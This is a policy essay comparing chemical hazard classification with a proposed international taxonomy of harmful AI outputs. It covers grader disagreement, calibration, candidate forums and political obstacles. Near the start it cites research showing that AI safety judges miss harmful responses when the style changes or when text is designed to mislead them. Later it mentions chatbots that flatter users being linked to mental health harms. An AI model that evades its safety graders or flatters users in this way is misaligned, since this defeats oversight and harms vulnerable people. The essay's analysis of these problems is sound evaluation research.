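### Automatic graders that disagree

Companies already use software to label harmful text on a very large scale. In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the University of Pennsylvania gave seven systems the same set of more than 1.3 million sentences. They generated the sentences by combining the names of 125 groups of people with different kinds of hostile language. The systems included moderation tools from OpenAI, Mistral and Google, and general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

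The systems often scored the same sentence very differently for hate speech, and the size of the gap depended on which group the sentence attacked. A post could therefore stay up on one platform and come down on another because the two had bought different software.

Every system had the same text, so missing data could not explain their differences, though it explains many of those in chemical classification. But the systems did not share a definition of hate speech. Some of the disagreement is like the old conflict over "highly toxic", and a common definition might remove it, but the study does not show how much would remain.

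A single grader can also be inconsistent. *Know Thy Judge*, a 2025 paper by Francisco Eiras and three colleagues, tested models that developers commonly use to judge whether responses are safe. A judge missed up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful responses when their style was changed. Some judges rated every harmful response as safe when given text designed to mislead them. A developer could therefore improve a chatbot's grade by changing its tone, whereas rewriting a chemical's data sheet does not make the chemical less toxic.

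### Which remedies suit AI outputs

The first remedy is a shared set of graded examples. Under some OECD guidelines for skin tests, a laboratory should show that it gets the right results on a set of known chemicals before using the method routinely. AI evaluators could do the same with, say, 500 responses in each hazard category, many of them close to the boundary. A panel from several countries would grade each response and record its reasons. Part of the set would have to stay secret so that nobody could train a grader on the answers.

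Evaluators could then use the examples to measure each grader's errors and correct for them. Suppose a chatbot's true violation rate is 2%. Laboratory A's grader catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 3% of safe responses. Laboratory B's catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.5%. The rate each laboratory observes is:

observed rate = true rate × share of violations caught + (1 − true rate) × share of safe responses flagged

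Laboratory A would report 4.7% and Laboratory B 2.1%, from identical responses. Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − share of safe responses flagged) / (share of violations caught − share of safe responses flagged)

For Laboratory A this is (4.74 − 3) / (90 − 3), or 2%, and Laboratory B gets the same answer.

The accuracy of the correction depends on how accurately the error rates are estimated. If Laboratory A had measured its false alarm rate on 1,000 safe examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 4%, and its corrected violation rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 3.1%. The reference set therefore needs thousands of safe responses as well as difficult ones. It needs both in every language, because the joint tests found that graders' reliability varied between languages.

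A central list of classification decisions, which the chemical negotiators have not finished, is less useful for most AI outputs than for chemicals. A classification of dicyclopentadiene is worth having even if it takes 20 months, because the substance will be the same in 20 years. But a chatbot rarely writes the same answer twice, and its developer may have replaced it before the experts finish. A list is more useful for material that people copy exactly. Child-protection organisations already keep lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which platforms use to find further copies without judging each one again.

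A short list of rulings on recurring questions would still help. If evaluators keep disagreeing about whether advice on extreme dieting counts as self-harm, the panel could decide the question once, publish its reasons and add a few examples to the reference set. South Korea's reviews suggest that this works best when the people who disagreed discuss the questions together, in small batches.

People in different countries also disagree about what is harmful, and calibration should not hide this. If Indian and American panel members consistently grade the same responses differently, averaging their grades would produce a standard that neither country uses. The reference set should instead record both grades, and evaluators should report a separate violation rate under each country's grades.

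## Who could negotiate an AI taxonomy, and why governments would agree

Exporters supported the GHS because they were paying for several labels and repeated tests on the same product. Many countries had no system of their own and wanted one they could adopt. A taxonomy of AI outputs would need supporters with equally practical reasons, and a forum that the United States, China and the EU are all willing to use.

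### What companies and governments would gain

The American government also wanted influence over the GHS. In a 1997 notice, the State Department predicted that many countries would adopt the system and that trade in chemicals would then largely depend on following it, so American agencies had good reason to help write it. The department apparently lacked good figures on what the conflicting rules cost, since it asked companies for them in the same notice.

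Figures for AI are just as scarce, and most of the evidence is testimony. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. According to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys said there that operating worldwide made complying with every rule and standard much more burdensome. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that conflicting rules were hardest on small firms, researchers and developers from low-income countries. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that common evaluation methods would spare developers the cost of duplicate certification, but neither it nor the two speakers estimated the cost.

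A rough calculation suggests that differing national definitions would burden small developers most. Suppose five countries each require a test of 12,000 prompts, the size of AILuminate's official set, and each applies its own definitions. If people spend two minutes grading each response, one test takes 400 hours and all five take 2,000, or about a year's work for one person. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a start-up with six employees might not enter all five markets. With shared definitions, a developer could grade the responses once and save 1,600 hours.

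The parallel with chemicals is weak in that there were hundreds of thousands of hazardous chemical products to classify, while a fairly small number of AI models underlie most applications. Shared tests would therefore save less for large developers than for the many companies that adapt their models.

Chemical exporters also had to follow the rules of any country they sold to, whereas many AI rules are voluntary or postponed. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU has deferred the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, and that a June 2026 US executive order rules out mandatory licensing. A developer that dislikes conflicting rules can lobby for fewer rules, which may save it more than a common standard would.

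Ahmed also doubted that a shared taxonomy would be enough. Infosys had tried to use an AI model to match requirements across rules, and found that the same word could involve different work under different rules. In his example, "transparency" means an explainable model in an ISO standard, but evidence and system logs in the EU AI Act. He wanted the mapping done at the level of individual controls.

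Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, was more optimistic. Japan and its partners were comparing the G7's code of conduct for AI developers with a framework from the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN, and had found many more similarities than gaps. Both experiences are plausible, because voluntary codes use general terms and are easier to match than legal duties. For output hazards, Ahmed's warning means governments would have to share criteria and graded examples as well as category names.

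A ready-made taxonomy could save countries without rules of their own a lot of work, but it is probably not what they want most. Costa Rica's representative, who co-chaired the session, said that 118 countries were not meaningfully involved in the main international discussions of AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries had a national AI strategy. In the consultations before the Dialogue, governments ranked help with building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner and colleagues). *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, identifies access to AI technology as the theme most likely to produce commitments.

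Negotiators could combine the two interests. A country that adopted the shared categories might receive test prompts in its own languages, training for its evaluators and computing time to run the tests. Kenya would then benefit even if it had no large AI developer to regulate.

### The candidate forums

| Forum | Do the US, China and the EU all take part? | Could it approve a shared text? | Status in late 2026 |
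|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | No, China is not a member | Yes, for its members | Permanent organisation |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | Yes, the EU through its countries' standards bodies | Yes, as a voluntary standard | Standing committee |
| International network of AI institutes | No, China is not a member | No | Informal network |
| UN Global Dialogue | Yes | No, its role is discussion | One more session authorised, in May 2027 |
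| UN scientific panel | Its members are individual experts | No, it assesses evidence | First report presented, three-year remit |
| MLCommons | It has no government delegations | Only for its own tests | Independent association |

**The OECD** has the most relevant experience, since it wrote the health and environmental criteria for the GHS, and it has permanent staff who work on AI. In a submission to the Dialogue, the OECD (2026) offered its definition of an AI system, its framework for classifying systems and its common form for reporting incidents as shared references. China's absence from the OECD would matter more than it did for chemicals, because China is now one of the two main producers of AI models. The G20 provides an indirect route, since its members, including China, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's in 2019.

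**The ISO/IEC committee**, JTC 1/SC 42, brings together national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China. The American body runs its secretariat. A draft international standard normally passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. This vote gives the committee a way to settle disagreements, which the OECD's procedure for chemicals lacked. The committee's 2022 vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines basic AI terms. The committee would be a good place to agree on codes, document headings and test reports, but standards engineers have no particular authority to decide what counts as hate speech. ISO also sells most of its standards, whereas anyone can read the GHS for free.

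**The network of AI institutes** has the people who test models. Its founding members include the United States, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. In joint exercises, members have already found problems with translation and automatic grading. The network could produce the graded examples that a taxonomy needs. It has no treaty and no procedure for adopting rules, so governments would have to approve its work elsewhere.

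**The UN Dialogue** has the widest membership. EJIL: Talk! counts nearly 170 states at the Geneva meeting, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries. But its mandate covers only one more session, according to participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise. That session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The main difficulty is that including every country gives the process legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

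**The UN scientific panel** has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its first report documents links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe mental health harms, which is the kind of evidence a custodian would need before adding a hazard. The panel's leaders declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise its evidence, and they would probably refuse to draft categories for the same reason. The panel could still review the evidence for a category that someone else proposed.

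**MLCommons** is the only candidate with a finished list of output hazards and a working test for it. Companies and researchers can revise that list without waiting for governments to negotiate. But governments have no votes in MLCommons, so a regulator that wrote the list into law would be relying on a text that others could change.

No single forum has the members, the technical staff and the authority to do the whole job. The chemical negotiators had much the same problem in 1992, before a coordinating group divided the work.

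### The EU–US list of AI terms

The EU and the United States have already tried to agree on AI vocabulary through the Trade and Technology Council, a forum they created in June 2021. The first edition of the council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* appeared in 2023 and defines 65 terms.

The drafters first chose terms essential to a risk-based approach and useful for cooperation. They then compared existing European and American definitions, and either adopted one or combined them. Combined definitions could be awkward. For "adversarial machine learning", the European definition described an input designed to fool a model, while the American one described the practice of making models resist such attacks. The first edition joined the two, so one term covered both the attack and the defence. The second edition kept only the field of study.

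A larger gap in the list was the 41 "pending" terms that an annex named but the drafters left undefined, because legislatures or other institutions were still working on them. They included "harm", "risk", "incident", "misuse" and "artificial intelligence", which are the words a hazard taxonomy needs most. Postponing them was a sensible way to avoid interfering with the AI Act, but it meant that the two sides agreed first on terms such as "big data", over which they had little reason to disagree.

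Six experts prepared the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence Second Edition*. Three came from the American standards agency NIST, one from the European Commission and two from European research and advisory organisations. They received 34 outside contributions, amended 24 terms and added 13. Nobody had commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, which the experts took as a sign of emerging consensus. With so few contributions, the lack of comments could also mean that nobody had a strong opinion.

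Four of the new entries defined terms that had been pending. The experts took the definitions of "AI system" and its life cycle from the OECD, and those of "deepfake" and "training data" from the AI Act. They could therefore settle a term by using an established international definition or one from a law that one side had finished. "Harm", "risk", "incident" and "misuse" were still missing. The new entries included confabulation, which is close to an output hazard, but the list had no severity grades or tests for it.

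The US and EU reaffirmed the importance of their Trade and Technology Council at its last meeting, in April 2024, in the USTR's *US-EU Joint Statement Trade and Technology Council*. *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, predicted that the new administration would ignore the council without formally abolishing it. The European Commission now describes the council as "no longer active" and has set 30 September 2026 as the closing date for the council's online community.

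People can still read and reuse the definitions, but the council that was supposed to expand them no longer exists. The GHS has survived several changes of American government because a standing UN sub-committee maintains it. An AI taxonomy would need a similar body from the start, especially if two or three governments drafted it.

### Political obstacles

The current American government dislikes international regulation of AI. In November 2026 President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The United States took part in the Dialogue only at working level, and its representative emphasised adoption, growth and liberty.

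This opposition need not rule out a voluntary taxonomy. The United States chaired the group that coordinated the GHS, which is also voluntary. A shared list of hazards for testing could fit the June executive order, which asks developers to agree to give the government early access to certain advanced models. American officials would still worry that the EU or a US state might later make the list compulsory. They might accept it only if it stated that adopting a category creates no duty to restrict anything.

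It is also unclear which American agency would negotiate. For chemicals, the State Department coordinated the agencies that regulated workplaces, transport, consumer products and the environment, and each led on the subjects it knew. The executive order gives the main roles to the Treasury and two security agencies, and gives NIST only a consulting role. Yet NIST's AI centre has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. If the security agencies took charge, they would probably favour a short list of hazards covering weapons and cyberattacks, and be less interested in bad medical advice.

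China is building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, and its headquarters are expected to be in Shanghai. It might promote China's list of 31 risks while Western countries use other lists, much as the Soviet bloc had its own system for chemicals.

Governments also disagree about principles. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the Dialogue statement by the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their approach on human rights law. But Japan's statement didn't mention human rights either, so the division is not simply between democracies and other governments. A taxonomy could avoid part of this dispute by defining outputs without a preamble on values, but any category on political speech would revive it.

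Smaller countries have reason to suspect that the largest AI producers would choose the tests. Costa Rica's representative said that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States and China accounted for 88% of the total. She argued that countries with the most computing power have more influence over which risks and languages evaluators test.

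### The pressure from models that cross borders

American companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have already adopted Chinese open-weight models, according to a report by two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The models are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt.

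An American company that downloads such a model needs to know what the model might output to customers. A pass under the Chinese standard would not show whether the model gives out weapons instructions, because that standard does not score them separately. The company could run another test itself, but shared categories would let it use the Chinese results as well.

The House report instead recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives. Cross-border use can therefore lead to a ban as easily as to a common standard. The pressure for a standard is probably stronger in countries that must choose between closed American systems and open Chinese ones, since they cannot replace both.

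Open weights also make China's consent less necessary. Anyone with the hardware can test a downloaded Chinese model under any taxonomy, just as a laboratory can test an imported solvent. Testing a closed American system requires more cooperation from the developer, who controls access and can change the version.

### Three possible designs

| Design | Who would write it | Who would have little say |
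|---|---|---|
| One UN text | Government delegations | Countries that cannot send experts, and people harmed by AI |
| Technical work divided between bodies | The OECD, AI institutes, standards bodies and specialists in each hazard | China in the OECD and institute work, and most developing countries |
| A standard from industry and evaluators | MLCommons or a similar group | Governments, until the text is finished, and speakers of untested languages |

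The first design would resemble a roadmap in the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which proposes a single framework with annexes that governments could negotiate and implement. This design would work better for approving a finished list than for writing one. Every country would formally be included, but small delegations could not follow technical talks on every hazard, and developers and charities would depend on governments to propose their wording. The Dialogue also has no mandate to draft such a text, and one determined government could keep a consensus text vague for years.

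The work could be divided as it was for chemicals, with specialists setting the criteria for each hazard. The OECD could compare existing definitions, the AI institutes could prepare tests, and the ISO/IEC committee could standardise the documents. Chatham House favours a related approach, in which small coalitions work on particular problems and the UN connects them.

China would be missing from two of the main technical groups. It also had less influence than OECD members over the chemical health criteria, but it later adopted the GHS. It has less reason to accept a similar role for AI because it now has its own standard and leading developers. The institutes could invite Chinese laboratories to grade the same examples for a few serious hazards without making China a full member. In a sign of interest, a Chinese government research academy used another UN summit in July to invite organisations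 worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. Developing countries would need funded places in the technical groups, or they would see the criteria only after others had settled them.

An industry standard would be quickest, because the first version already exists. Governments could test it before deciding whether to cite it, much as the GHS adopted data-sheet headings from an existing international standard. The main danger is that companies would help define the failures that regulators later judge them on. They might also leave out hazards that are expensive to test, such as harm that develops over long conversations. A government planning to cite the standard should therefore ask for a vote on later changes, or cite a fixed version.

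The second design, starting with an industry list and ending with UN approval, looks the most practical. It is slower than leaving the work to MLCommons, but it gives governments a say in the criteria before they have to defend them at home. It also lets work on weapons or abuse material continue if talks on hate speech fail.

Child protection would be a good first subject. G7 leaders agreed in June 2026 to coordinate measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and the leaders of the UN Dialogue made protecting children a recurring theme of their September summary. The two processes include different countries, but participants in both want to prevent some of the same outputs.

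Costa Rica has proposed that countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and multilingual test methods before the May 2027 session, which is five months away. The chemical negotiators took nine years after India's resolution to agree on most of the criteria for single substances. By May, a small group could realistically compare the main AI taxonomies and mark which definitions each government has the power to change.
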